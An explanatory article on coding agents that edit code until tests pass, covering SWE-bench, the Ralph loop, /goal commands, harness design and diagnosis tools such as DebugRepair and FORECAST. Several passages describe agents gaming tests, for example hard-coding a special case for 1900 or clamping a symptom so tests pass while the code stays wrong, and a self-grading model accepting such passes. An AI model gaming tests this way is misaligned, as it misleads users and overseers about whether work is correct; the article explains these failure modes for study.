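# Coding agents that iterate until tests pass: how the loop works and why it is considered fragile

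## What coding agents and tests are, and where the loop came from

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in repeated steps to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text and code to write more of either on request. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and controls whether it continues. In *Designing agentic loops*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) prefers to define an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

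When the task is to repair or extend a program, the program's tests are usually among those tools. In the test-feedback loop, the agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the results and edits again until it meets a stopping rule, most often that every test passes. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) calls repair loops of this kind a core design pattern in software engineering systems that use language models. Developers both rely on the loop and distrust it because of what tests can and cannot establish.

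### Tests, regressions and oracles

An automated test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. For example, if a function returns the number of days in a month, one test might check that it returns 28 for February 2023 and another that it returns 29 for February 2024. If the function returns anything else, the test fails and typically prints the expected value beside the actual one. Because the comparison is automatic, a project can collect thousands of tests into a test suite and rerun them after every change.

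Some tests in a suite check for behaviour that the program should have but does not yet. Most of the others check that existing behaviour still works. A change that breaks something that used to work is called a regression. Regressions are common in large programs because distant parts depend on one another in ways that are hard to see from the file being fixed.

In software engineering, an oracle is whatever determines whether a program's behaviour is right. For the calendar function, the oracle could be a person who knows the calendar or a trusted older program. In the test-feedback loop it is usually the test suite, which covers only the cases that somebody wrote down. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes both of the February tests above, but it is wrong because it gives February 1900 29 days instead of 28.

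### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Much of the research on coding agents uses *SWE-bench*, or a benchmark derived from it, to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the records of GitHub, the site where many programmers keep and discuss their code. A GitHub user can open an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and a contributor can answer with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code.

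The researchers began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, a sign that the contributor had written tests for the fix. They then ran those tests with and without the contributor's fix and threw out every pull request in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

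In each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages about 195 words, and the codebase as it was before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines of the program to change and how. The human patches that originally closed these issues changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

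The evaluation applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check whether the patch fixes the issue. The remaining tests, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken existing behavior. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies cleanly and all of these tests pass. No one has to read the code to score it. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have at least two fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a single test determines whether the issue counts as fixed.

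The contributor's pull request added the fail-to-pass tests, so the codebase the model receives does not contain them. They are hidden tests, used only to judge the finished code. Visible tests are those whose results the agent sees while it works. On SWE-bench, these are the tests already in the project plus any the agent writes. Everyday use is often less strict, because developers may use the same tests to guide the agent and then to judge its finished code.

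Tests that a contributor wrote for their own fix are not always a fair check of someone else's. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists the problems found in SWE-bench: overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions and software environments that are hard to set up. In 2024 OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a revised set, SWE-bench Verified, to address them.

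Claude 2, the best model in the original study, resolved only 1.96% of the issues. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its patch in one attempt, with no loop and without running anything. Only about 43% of its patches could be applied to the code.

### From random edits to repository agents

The idea of editing until the tests pass is older than language models that can program. In 2009 Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest described a method they later named GenProg. It took a program with a known bug, at least one test that failed because of the bug, and a set of tests that passed. It then generated variants by deleting statements, swapping them or copying in others from elsewhere in the program, favoring edits to lines that the failing test had executed. It built further variants from those that passed more tests,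 and stopped when one passed them all. Researchers call this approach generate-and-validate repair. GenProg did not work out why the program failed, and later studies found that many patches from early systems of this type were wrong even though they passed the tests.

Unlike GenProg, a language model can read the error message when code fails. Two 2023 papers built on this. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen and colleagues gave a model the results of running its own code and had it explain the code before revising it. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues had the model write a short reflection on why an attempt had failed and gave it that reflection for the next attempt. The programming problems in both papers were mostly short and self-contained, unlike work on a codebase of 3,000 files.

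*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to whole repositories, which hold a project's code and its history. At each step the model wrote a brief thought and one command, and the system ran the command and returned the output. The commands were deliberately few and simple. The model could search for files, view up to 100 lines at a time and replace a range of lines, and the interface discarded any edit that a syntax checker found invalid. The model could also run tests and other programs. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of SWE-bench tasks, against 3.8% for the best earlier system, which was not interactive.

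A comparison on a 300-task subset gives a rough idea of how much of that improvement comes from the loop. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% of the tasks when it wrote a patch in one attempt from retrieved files. It resolved 11% when it could work step by step in an ordinary Linux command line, and 18% with SWE-agent's special interface. Interaction therefore raised the success rate to about four times that of the single attempt, even without the special interface. But the command line also let the model search the repository for itself, and the comparison does not separate the value of searching from the value of running tests. A solved task cost $1.67 on average with SWE-agent, compared with 13 cents with the single attempt.

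### Ralph, /goal and "loop engineering"

A SWE-agent run ended when the model submitted its work or had spent $4, in which case the harness submitted any existing edits. Commercial coding agents also stopped when the model judged the job done, and the user then typed the next instruction. In 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley removed the wait for the user with a loop in the shell, the program that runs typed commands. He named it the Ralph Wiggum technique, after a character in *The Simpsons*. The blog post *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026) gives its shortest form as `while :; do claude ; done`, which restarts Claude Code every time it finishes, indefinitely. Each pass begins with an empty conversation, so information from earlier passes carries over only if it was saved in the files.

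Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls first meeting Huntley in June 2025 and describes the technique going viral in the last weeks of that year. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* dates the example Huntley shared to July and says Anthropic had turned the idea into an official Claude Code plugin by late 2025. The plugin works inside the session. When the agent tries to stop, a small script blocks the stop and supplies the prompt again, up to a maximum number of iterations if the user sets one. *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, by a developer who had published an open-source template for the technique, concludes that the plugin missed the point and that the loop itself was seldom useful.

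The makers of the agents then built the idea into their products as a command, /goal. OpenAI added it to the Codex command-line program in version 0.128.0 on April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described it as OpenAI's "own version of the Ralph loop". Anthropic's documentation gives no launch date for the equivalent command in Claude Code. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) and claude-core's third-party course, *The /goal Command*, both date it to May 2026, and the course specifies version 2.1.139.

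In both products, the user states a condition and the agent keeps working until it is met. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* contrasts an ordinary prompt, in which the user asks for the next thing, with a goal, which means "keep working until this outcome is true". When a turn ends and nothing else is waiting, Codex checks the evidence and either continues or finishes. It also stops if the budget runs out, which OpenAI distinguishes from completing the goal. OpenAI says a run can last several hours without user input.

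The two commands differ in which model decides that the work is finished. In Codex, the working model may mark its own goal complete, but it is instructed to compare the objective with evidence such as files, logs and test results. In Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and judges the condition met, not yet met or impossible. Using a second model partly addresses a complaint from Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud. Jacobs's *Meet "loop engineering"* quotes him as saying that the model that wrote the code is "way too nice grading its own homework".

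Anthropic explains that the second model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the working model's output has put into the conversation. It can judge a condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass" because the working model runs those tests and the result appears in the transcript. But if the tests pass for a bad reason, the transcript may contain the same passing result. Users who want a mechanical check can instead have Claude Code run a script at the end of each turn.

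By the summer of 2026, developers were calling the practice of setting up such arrangements "loop engineering". Jacobs quotes a June 11 post by Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, who told developers to stop prompting coding agents and instead design "loops that prompt your agents". Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), published on June 30, defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". This definition also covers tasks other than testing, such as summarising a team's messages every morning or sorting bug reports on a schedule. The test-feedback loop is of the type Anthropic calls goal-based, in which the user hands over the decision to stop.

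### What the two sides disagree about

A model that writes a change in one attempt has to guess many things, such as which version of a library the machine has or which other files call the function it is repairing. A failing test replaces some of those guesses with an observation. This is Willison's main argument for the loop. He describes coding agents as "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems", recommends them for problems that have a clear criterion for success and take tedious trial and error to solve, and thinks that a good test suite massively increases their value.

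Sources differ on how much a passing test proves. DreamHost, a web hosting company, explains Ralph as a loop that checks the agent's output against "something that can't lie", and gives tests as its first example. PHP Architect, a publisher for programmers, warns that "Passing tests is not the same as a good solution." Kiecker and colleagues define a repair loop as a cycle that runs until it produces a correct solution or reaches its limit, but later acknowledge that compiling and testing may not fully capture whether code does what it should. A harness that relies on tests can detect a pass but has no other way to check correctness. Given the two February tests, it would stop at the function that makes every fourth year a leap year and report success. The loop lets a model correct errors it could not have foreseen, but because the tests define success, it gives the model no feedback about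 errors that no test covers.

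## How one pass through the loop works

The pseudocode below outlines the full test-feedback loop in plain words. The target tests are the ones that check the behaviour being repaired, and the context is all the text the model receives when it runs.

```
result = run(target tests)
repeat:
    add shorten(result) to the context
    edit = model(context)
    apply edit to the program
    result = run(target tests)
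    if every target test passed:
        result = run(full suite)
        if every test passed: stop and report success
    if the budget has run out: stop and report failure
```

The repair tools that Kiecker and colleagues tested follow a fixed script much like this one. A coding agent is less constrained because the model chooses each command. It may read five files before its first edit, or make several edits between test runs. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) sorted the steps of 600 published agent runs and found that about 30% were edits and 67% were reading files or running commands.

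### The leap-year function as an illustration

In this hypothetical example, an agent has to repair a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are those divisible by 4, except for century years, which must be divisible by 400. The original function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. Four visible tests cover 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The last column of the table shows a year that no test covers.

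| Rule in the function | 1900 | 2000 | 2023 | 2024 | 2100 (no test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | fail | pass | pass | pass | wrong |
| Divisible by 4, but not by 100 | pass | fail | pass | pass | right |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100, or divisible by 400 | pass | pass | pass | pass | right |
| Divisible by 4, and not the year 1900 | pass | pass | pass | pass | wrong |

The agent runs the tests, and the one for 1900 fails because the leap-year function returns True where the test expects False. In its first pass, the agent changes the function to exclude all century years. The test for 1900 now passes, but the full suite shows that the test for 2000, which used to pass, now fails. In its second pass, the agent restores the years divisible by 400, after which every test passes and the loop stops.

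The last row shows a shortcut. If the agent adds a special case for 1900, every test passes after one edit and the loop reports the same success, even though the function is still wrong for 2100.

### From the test run to the model's context

A large project's full test suite can take minutes or hours, so an agent usually starts with the few tests closest to the change. It may never run more than those. If the agent in the example had rerun only the test for 1900, it would have finished after its first edit and left the code wrong for the year 2000.

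Test runs can mislead in other ways. The Codex tool that runs commands has a time limit setting (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*), and a test suite that hits such a limit has neither passed nor failed. Tests sometimes fail because of a missing package or a slow network. If the model treats such a failure as a bug, it may change correct code.

The test results given to the model can vary in detail. A pass-or-fail result shows only that, for example, one of four tests failed. An error trace adds which test failed and on which line, usually with the expected and actual values. Runtime values show what the variables held while the program ran, for example that dividing 1900 by 4 left a remainder of 0, so the function returned True. Getting runtime values usually takes extra work, such as adding print statements or running the program in a debugger.

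Repair systems differ in which of these they use. Kiecker and colleagues list tools that work from compiler and runtime errors, and one, LDB, that works from execution graphs, which map the path a program takes through its code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists errors and tests as the feedback for Self-Debugging. For AutoSafeCoder, which also feeds the program unusual inputs to make it fail, it lists security alerts, traces and tests. More detail helps locate a fault, but none of this feedback covers 2100 unless somebody runs the function on that year.

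The harness captures whatever the tests print, which is usually short. In Kumar's sample, which covers two harnesses and two models, the median command output was between 118 and 286 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the combination. Nine in ten outputs were shorter than about 1,260 tokens. These figures cover every kind of command, not just tests, and one of the harnesses, SWE-agent, keeps its outputs short by design. The largest outputs exceeded 33,000 tokens, and harnesses set limits for such cases.

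The effect of an output limit depends on which part of the output is removed. In late 2025, Kellogg (2025) relayed in *Bluesky Thread* a complaint by the developer Mario Zechner that Codex showed the model only the first and last 128 lines of any output longer than 256 lines. If a test program printed a long list of failures, many of them would be in the omitted middle. In *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a reply confirmed a bug in a June 2026 version of Cursor's command-line program. The program cut output at 20,000 characters but saved the overflow to a file only when the output exceeded 40,000, so when the length was between the two limits, the overflow was lost. The suggested workaround was to send the output to a file and have the agent read that.

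Filtering by content is safer than cutting by length. *WatchPoint* (2026) describes a filter for the output of Playwright, a tool for testing websites, which can run to thousands of lines. The filter removes colour codes, keeps only the first copy of a repeated message and drops the lines of the error trace that come from Playwright itself. It then cuts the text to 3,000 characters. This typically leaves 5 to 15 lines per failing test, with the expected value, the received value and the line number. However, collapsing repeated messages may hide from the model whether one test failed or twenty.

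*A Self-Evolving Framework for Efficient Terminal Agents via Observational Context Compression* (2026) lists details that any shortening of terminal output must preserve, such as error messages, stack traces, the final pass or fail line, and exit codes (numbers that indicate whether a command succeeded).

Some harnesses save the full output so the model can search it later. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) moves outputs of more than 8,000 characters to a file and gives the model a hint on how to search it. This helps only if the model follows the hint. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) studied logs from a program that passes data such as issue lists and code reviews to several coding agents. When a response was too long and an agent received only the first part, it never asked for the next. The researchers say this result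 does not hold in two outside collections of logs, and the responses were mostly lists, so it is weak evidence about how agents handle test output.

### How the context fills up

The harness adds the shortened result to the context and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt contains the entire previous prompt, with the latest output added at the end. One user request can lead to hundreds of commands, and the conversation may outgrow the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. When the conversation passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

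Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of trimming the history in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a harness with interchangeable parts and ran four models on SWE-bench Verified. Without trimming, 79% of runs overflowed a context window of 32,000 tokens and ended at that point, compared with 9% for a window of 128,000 tokens. Trimming prevented every overflow and raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 36 percentage points in the small window and about 3 in the large one.

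Agents seem to no longer need most of the information that trimming discards. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts a line of output as used if some detail from it, such as a number or file path, appears later in the agent's writing. By that measure, agents used 27% of the tokens in their tool outputs and used nothing from 36% of the outputs. The measure probably understates real use, because a line can influence the model's next edit without the model mentioning it. Fan and colleagues tested 64 settings in which their harness stored the removed outputs and gave the model a tool to retrieve them. In 36 of those settings no model used the tool, and agents solved no more tasks when the outputs were stored than when they were deleted.

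The record of failed attempts is riskier to drop, because an agent can repeat an edit that broke something if its history no longer includes that edit.

### From the edit to the next test run

The model then writes an edit. The pseudocode doesn't require it to explain the failure first. It could respond to the same failing test by excluding all century years or by adding a special case for 1900.

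Applying the edit can also fail. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model names a file, quotes the exact text to replace and supplies the new text, so an error in the quoted text can make the edit fail. The harness returns such errors to the model as ordinary results so that it can try again. It also blocks edits to any file the model has not read in the current session, and detects whether something else has changed the file since the model read it. After each edit to a Python file, a quick checker looks for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports, so that the model can fix them before using a step to run the tests.

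These checks are part of the harness's dedicated editing tools, so a model with only a command line doesn't get them. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the tools lowered the smallest model's success rate from 25% to 10%. But the largest model did slightly better with the command line alone, 69% against 66%, at less than half the cost.

Users can add their own checks with hooks, which *YUL* (2026) describes as commands that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop, whatever the model decides. A hook can tidy the formatting after every edit, or block a command before it runs and send the model a message in place of the result. If a hook reformats a file, the version in the model's context may no longer match the one on disk, and the model's next edit may fail.

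After the edit, the agent reruns the target tests and, once they pass, the full suite. This order saves time because the agent doesn't run thousands of tests while a target test still fails. In the example, the full suite exposed the damage to 2000. In real projects, some tests often fail before the agent changes anything. A harness that waits for every test to pass will then push the agent towards unrelated bugs, so the harness needs a record of which tests passed at the start.

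Agents can also check more than they need to. Fan and colleagues had models keep a written plan of their progress. This cut the cost of running the two strongest models on SWE-bench Verified by about 30%, mostly because they ran fewer checks after the edit. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points, but neither drop was statistically significant.

### The loop inside a session and the loop around it

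All of these steps can take place in an inner loop within one session of a coding agent. The loop ends when the model replies to the user without requesting another command. In *The Coming Loop*, the developer Armin Ronacher (2026) distinguishes it from a second loop outside the agent, in which a harness checks whether work should continue after the model stops. If so, the harness can continue the same session, insert another message, start a fresh session with a changed context or send the task to another machine.

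The outer loop takes more design work than the inner loop, which comes with the product. Macedo (2026) divides the outer loop in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* into a trigger that starts the work, a goal, the agent's own work, a check on the result and a stopping rule. A memory on disk carries progress and decisions from one round to the next.

That memory matters most when each round starts afresh, as in the Ralph technique. Suppose the leap-year agent's session ends after its first edit. In the next session, a new agent finds a function that excludes all centuries and a failing test for 2000. Unless the first agent left a note, the new one has no record of why the exclusion is there. If it removes the exclusion, the function handles 2000 correctly again but gets 1900 wrong, and a third agent may put the exclusion back. Kiecker and colleagues say repair tools limit the number of attempts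 partly because of this kind of oscillation, in which one repair introduces new faults.

Continuing the same session avoids that gap. With /goal in Claude Code, the conversation continues, and the model that checks the condition gives a short reason whenever the goal is not yet met. Anthropic says the working model uses this reason to guide its next turn. But the conversation also keeps every mistake until compaction removes some of the detail. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a design between the two. Its harness, Yuj, keeps a full record of the run but can show the model a smaller, changing view of it. Yuj also detects patterns such as repeated failing commands, or repeated reading without an edit, and responds to them in a fixed way.

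### A single chain, the best version so far, or a branching search

The outer loop also determines which version of the code the next attempt builds on. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies, scoring each version by the share of visible tests it passed.

The simplest design is a single chain of attempts, called Linear and credited to Huntley. Each attempt revises the previous attempt's code, and the last version is the result. A harmful edit near the end therefore stays in the finished code unless a later attempt repairs it.

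Autoresearch, a strategy the study credits to Andrej Karpathy, guards against this. It also refines the code along one chain, but it keeps track of the highest-scoring version and returns it. A late mistake that lowers the score then wastes only the time spent on it.

AIDE searches in branches. It picks the highest-scoring version found so far and derives a new one from it by drafting, debugging or improving, so the search can abandon a poor line of work without undoing it. The agent has access only to the history of its current branch, so it can repeat a mistake already made on a neighbouring one.

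Both Autoresearch and AIDE use the test score to choose between versions, but in the leap-year example the score doesn't reliably show which version is closer to correct. The original function passes three of the four tests. Excluding all centuries is half of the correct rule, but it also passes three, so a stricter loop that keeps only edits that raise the score would discard it. The special case for 1900 passes all four, and any of the three strategies would accept it. In SpecBench, too, code from all three strategies scored higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones.

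### When the loop stops

In the pseudocode, the loop stops when every test passes. This is easy to check because a test program normally reports the outcome in its exit code, but the agent can also easily make the tests pass in ways the user did not intend. Anthropic recommends writing a /goal condition that includes one measurable result, how Claude should prove it, and any limits that matter, such as "no other test file is modified".

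In an ordinary session, the agent itself reports that it has finished or, according to Anthropic, that it needs more context. It can do this much too early. Fan and colleagues found that without a written plan, their smallest model ended 69% of its SWE-bench Verified runs without editing any file, compared with 28% when it had a plan.

A budget of attempts, money or time stops the run if neither of these rules does. Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps per task. Limiting steps is sensible because, in Kumar's sample, the number of steps accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the average size of the outputs accounted for 4%. With /goal, users can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the second model judges that clause by reading the conversation, so it is less exact than a counter in the harness. The right size for a budget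 depends on what later attempts achieve, and Kiecker and colleagues found that most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs.

Some harnesses stop earlier if the agent appears stuck. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical commands in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing ones. Claude Code stops pursuing a goal if the agent replies for several turns without using a tool. Neither rule would catch an agent that keeps adding and removing the exclusion for centuries, because it alternates between edits and test runs and keeps using tools.

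The loop can also pause for the user, either because the model ends its turn with a question or because the harness holds a command until the user approves it. Willison notes that agents such as Claude Code ask for approval by default before almost every command, which he finds tedious and says seriously slows the trial and error that the loop is good for. Many users therefore turn these requests off. Doing so also removes a chance to notice an edit such as a special case for 1900, which anyone who knows the calendar would question.

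Macedo argues that a loop should report which of five ways it ended: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted. An error or running out of budget should never count as success. Of the 50 published loops he examined, 74% named their end states.

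## Diagnosing the fault versus editing until the tests pass

After a test fails, an agent can choose its next edit by blind iteration or by diagnosis. In blind iteration, the agent considers only whether its last edit made the tests pass, and if it didn't, tries something else. In diagnosis, the agent first gathers evidence about where and why the program fails, then makes an edit that addresses the cause. The test-feedback loop allows both because it checks the result of an edit and not the reasoning behind it.

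To diagnose a fault fully, the agent first reproduces the failure, ideally with a test or short script that fails every time. It then locates the part of the program involved and forms a hypothesis about the cause, for example that a function reads a variable before another function has updated it. Before editing any code, it checks the hypothesis against runtime evidence, such as the variable's printed value. This check separates a diagnosis from a guess because it can show that the hypothesis is wrong.

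Koch (2026) recommends a similar procedure in *Agentic Agile-V*, arguing that "Bug fixing is causal diagnosis, not feature generation." In Koch's version, the agent lists its hypotheses and the evidence it still lacks, writes a failing test where possible, and makes the smallest patch that works. It then explains why the patch works and what the patch does not address. This is one independent researcher's proposal, and Koch did not test it in an experiment.

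Real agents mix the two approaches. GenProg came close to pure trial and error, shuffling statements until the tests passed. But a language model that reads an error trace already has some evidence about the cause, even if it never writes down a hypothesis. SWE-agent's instructions include writing a script that reproduces the issue. RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent, states and revises hypotheses, but it also tries candidate fixes until one passes the tests. Agentless, a fixed pipeline, narrows down the fault's location, then samples 40 candidate patches and filters them with tests and a majority vote. Agents therefore differ in how much they establish about the cause before they edit.

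### Why a location is not a cause

Fault localization means finding the part of a program that contains the fault. The best-known automatic method, spectrum-based fault localization, records which lines each test runs, then ranks the lines by how strongly running them correlates with test failure. Some repair agents receive such a ranking before they start.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) shows what the ranking leaves out, using a short function that should return the middle of three numbers. The ranking puts line 6, which returns y, at the top. A passing test also runs line 6, but in that test x and y are equal, so y is a correct answer. In the failing test y is smaller than x, so y is wrong. The ranking identifies the line but misses the cause, which lies in how x and y compare when the program reaches that line.

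A ranking can be even less informative if the leap-year rule sits on a single line, because every test runs that line and the ranking does not separate the failing test from the others. Even with an exact location, an agent still has to choose between correcting a calculation, adding a special case and suppressing the error.

### Chart-24: an illegal value and a wrong variable

*DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of that choice using Chart-24, a bug from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. The faulty function takes a number, `value`, and returns a colour. It first forces `value` into a permitted range and stores the result as `v`. It then mistakenly calculates a colour component, `g`, from `value` instead of `v`. If `value` is out of range, `g` can be too, and the program crashes with an error about an illegal colour parameter.

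The error message is accurate but suggests the wrong repair. Since g is illegal, a model given only the code and the error tends to clamp g (force it into the legal range) just before the program uses it. The crash disappears and the tests pass, but the calculation still reads the wrong variable.

Printing the variables reveals the real fault. In the failing run, value is -0.5, v is 0.0 and g is -127. The function has corrected v, so the calculation that produces the illegal g must not be using it. Replacing one variable name fixes the fault.

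Chart-24 shows how a symptom can lead to the wrong repair, but the clamp may do little practical harm. The printed numbers fit a formula that scales the range 0 to 1 up to 0 to 255, since -0.5 times 255 is -127.5, which truncates to -127. With such a formula, clamping g to between 0 and 255 gives the same colours as calculating it from v. The repair mainly harms later developers, who inherit a corrected variable that the calculation doesn't use and a clamp that hides the mistake.

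DebugRepair automates print debugging. It first takes the ordinary approach of having the model attempt a repair from the code and the error. If that fails, the system cuts the failing test down to the statements relevant to the failure and has the model insert print statements into the faulty function. If the model's version does not compile or changes the program's behaviour, the system uses fixed rules to insert them instead. It then runs the program, returns the printed values to the model, and lets the model make several attempts before collecting new values. The system stops when a patch passes every test or the budget runs out.

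With GPT-3.5, DebugRepair correctly fixed 224 Defects4J bugs, an average of 26.2% more than earlier systems based on language models. With DeepSeek-V3 it fixed 295, which was 59 more than the next best system. Five other models fixed 51.3% more bugs on average with DebugRepair than without it. This comparison covers the whole system, including the trimmed tests and the repeated attempts, so it does not isolate the effect of the printed variables. However, Wu and colleagues report that each component contributed when they tested them separately.

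### How FORECAST builds a cause chain

DebugRepair gives the model values from a failing run and leaves it to work out which of them is wrong. Smytzek and colleagues built a tool, FORECAST, that compares failing runs with passing ones and gives the agent only the differences. It does this without a language model, in six steps:

1. FORECAST rewrites the program's source code so that the program reports what it does as it runs. The reports cover function calls, the branches taken, whether conditions hold, how values compare, and where the program sets a variable and later uses it.
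2. It runs the failing tests, and then passing tests that run some of the same code. A passing test that shares no code with the failing ones offers nothing to compare.
3. It merges all the runs into one tree of function calls. Each point in the tree is a function together with the calls that led to it, so a function that the program reaches by two routes appears twice.
4. Wherever both failing and passing runs reach the same point, it scores each observed feature by how well it separates them. If no single feature separates them perfectly, it also tries pairs of features joined by "and" or "or".
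5. It adds any call that only failing runs make.
6. It normally drops features that score below 0.6, removes duplicates, keeps at most ten and lists them in the order in which they occur.

The result is a cause chain, which FORECAST adds to the end of the issue text. The agent itself needs no modification.

The score in step 4 is the Matthews correlation coefficient, a standard measure of how well a yes-or-no feature predicts a yes-or-no outcome:

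```
score = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

a = failing observations where the feature holds
b = passing observations where the feature holds
c = failing observations where it does not hold
d = passing observations where it does not hold
```

A score of 1 means the feature holds in every failing observation and in no passing one, and a score of 0 means it is unrelated to failure.

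The researchers' example is a small program that evaluates arithmetic. Its subtraction code adds by mistake, so 2-3 gives 5, and two of its nine tests fail. One feature is that the next symbol is not a plus sign at the point where the program reads an expression in brackets. This holds in one of two failing observations and none of three passing ones, so the feature's score is 3 divided by the square root of 24, or about 0.61, just enough to stay in the chain.

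The finished chain has four entries: the next symbol is not a plus sign, the reading function returns a result, a multiplication evaluates a subtraction (a call that no passing run makes), and the program reads the left-hand number of the multiplication. The chain does not include the faulty line, because one of the passing tests, 1-0, also runs it. That test passes because adding zero gives the same answer as subtracting it. But the third entry does lead to the function that contains the fault.

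### What the cause chains added

Smytzek and colleagues tested FORECAST on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from SWE-bench. They used five agents and two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.5 27B. Each agent attempted every issue with each model, once with the cause chain and once without, for 6,000 attempts in all. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved. In both conditions, two of the agents could run the tests that SWE-bench uses for judging.

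| Agent | Could run the judging tests | Haiku 4.5, no chain | Haiku 4.5, chain | Qwen3.5, no chain | Qwen3.5, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | no | 56.0 | 67.0 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| SWE-agent | no | 53.3 | 71.3 | 23.0 | 54.3 |
| Agentless | no | 29.0 | 56.7 | 31.7 | 40.0 |
| AutoCodeRover | yes | 59.7 | 70.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| RepairAgent | yes | 44.3 | 89.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| All five | | 48.5 | 70.9 | 31.2 | 56.1 |

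Every agent resolved significantly more issues with the chain, whichever model it used. Across all ten combinations of agent and model, agents gained 758 resolved issues and lost 48. Chance variation does not explain the gains, because repeated runs of the same combination differed by at most seven issues and the smallest gain was 23.

One result in the table reflects a spending limit as well as the diagnosis. SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 rarely ended a run by itself. With the chain, 254 of its 300 runs reached the limit, and in 129 of those the code already contained a successful fix, compared with 10 of the 223 runs that reached the limit without the chain.

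The researchers then changed what the agents received to find out which part of the chain mattered, testing only Qwen3.5 with two of the agents. The table shows how many of the 300 issues the agents resolved. The first two rows are averages of three runs.

| Added to the issue text | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| The cause chain | 198.3 | 173.0 |
| The chain of another issue in the same project | 119 | 54 |
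| The same causes in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the locations named in the chain | 125 | 66 |
| A ranking of the ten most suspicious methods | 126 | not tested |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | not tested |
| The cause chain and the test output | 234 | not tested |

RepairAgent has no figures in the last three rows because it already had the ranking and could run the tests.

A chain from a different issue made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from extra text or its format. With the locations alone, mini-SWE-agent kept only 9% of the gain and RepairAgent kept 12%. This is the most direct measurement of how much knowing the cause adds to knowing the location. Shuffling the causes preserved about 40% of the gain, so their order mattered too.

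The output of the failing tests, which is the kind of feedback an ordinary test-feedback loop provides, also kept 40% of mini-SWE-agent's gain. The chain helped more, but the two together did better than either alone, which suggests that an agent with a good diagnosis should still see the test output.

Whether the chains identified the true causes is less clear. In 134 of the 300 issues, no part of the chain was in a file that the developers' fix changed. The chains still improved agents' results on those issues by 20.7 percentage points with Haiku 4.5 and 22.8 with Qwen3.5, slightly less than on the others. In a sample that the researchers inspected by hand, about half the chains contained no cause near the fault. They conclude that a chain helps by showing which code the failing test uses and where its run departs from the passing runs. The agent still has to work out the cause from that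 evidence.

The researchers also compared 100 successful patches, 50 from each of two combinations, with the developers' own. In the two samples, 43 and 45 of the 50 patches behaved as the developers' did, and the rest passed the tests but missed part of the intended change. One researcher judged all 100 patches and knew which ones came from runs with a chain.

### The tests behind the diagnosis

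FORECAST built its chains from the tests that SWE-bench uses to judge patches. These tests are normally hidden from mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and Agentless, so the chain gave them information they would not otherwise have. In the test-output control, seeing the failing tests and their output let mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 resolve 32 more issues, compared with 80 more with the chain. A substantial part of the gain for these three agents may therefore come from access to the tests rather than the comparison of runs.

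RepairAgent provides a better test of the comparison because it could already run the same tests as often as its budget allowed, and it received a ranking of suspicious methods in both conditions. Yet it gained more than any other agent, going from 133 to 268 resolved issues with Haiku 4.5 and from 50 to 170 with Qwen3.5. It lost only one issue with each model.

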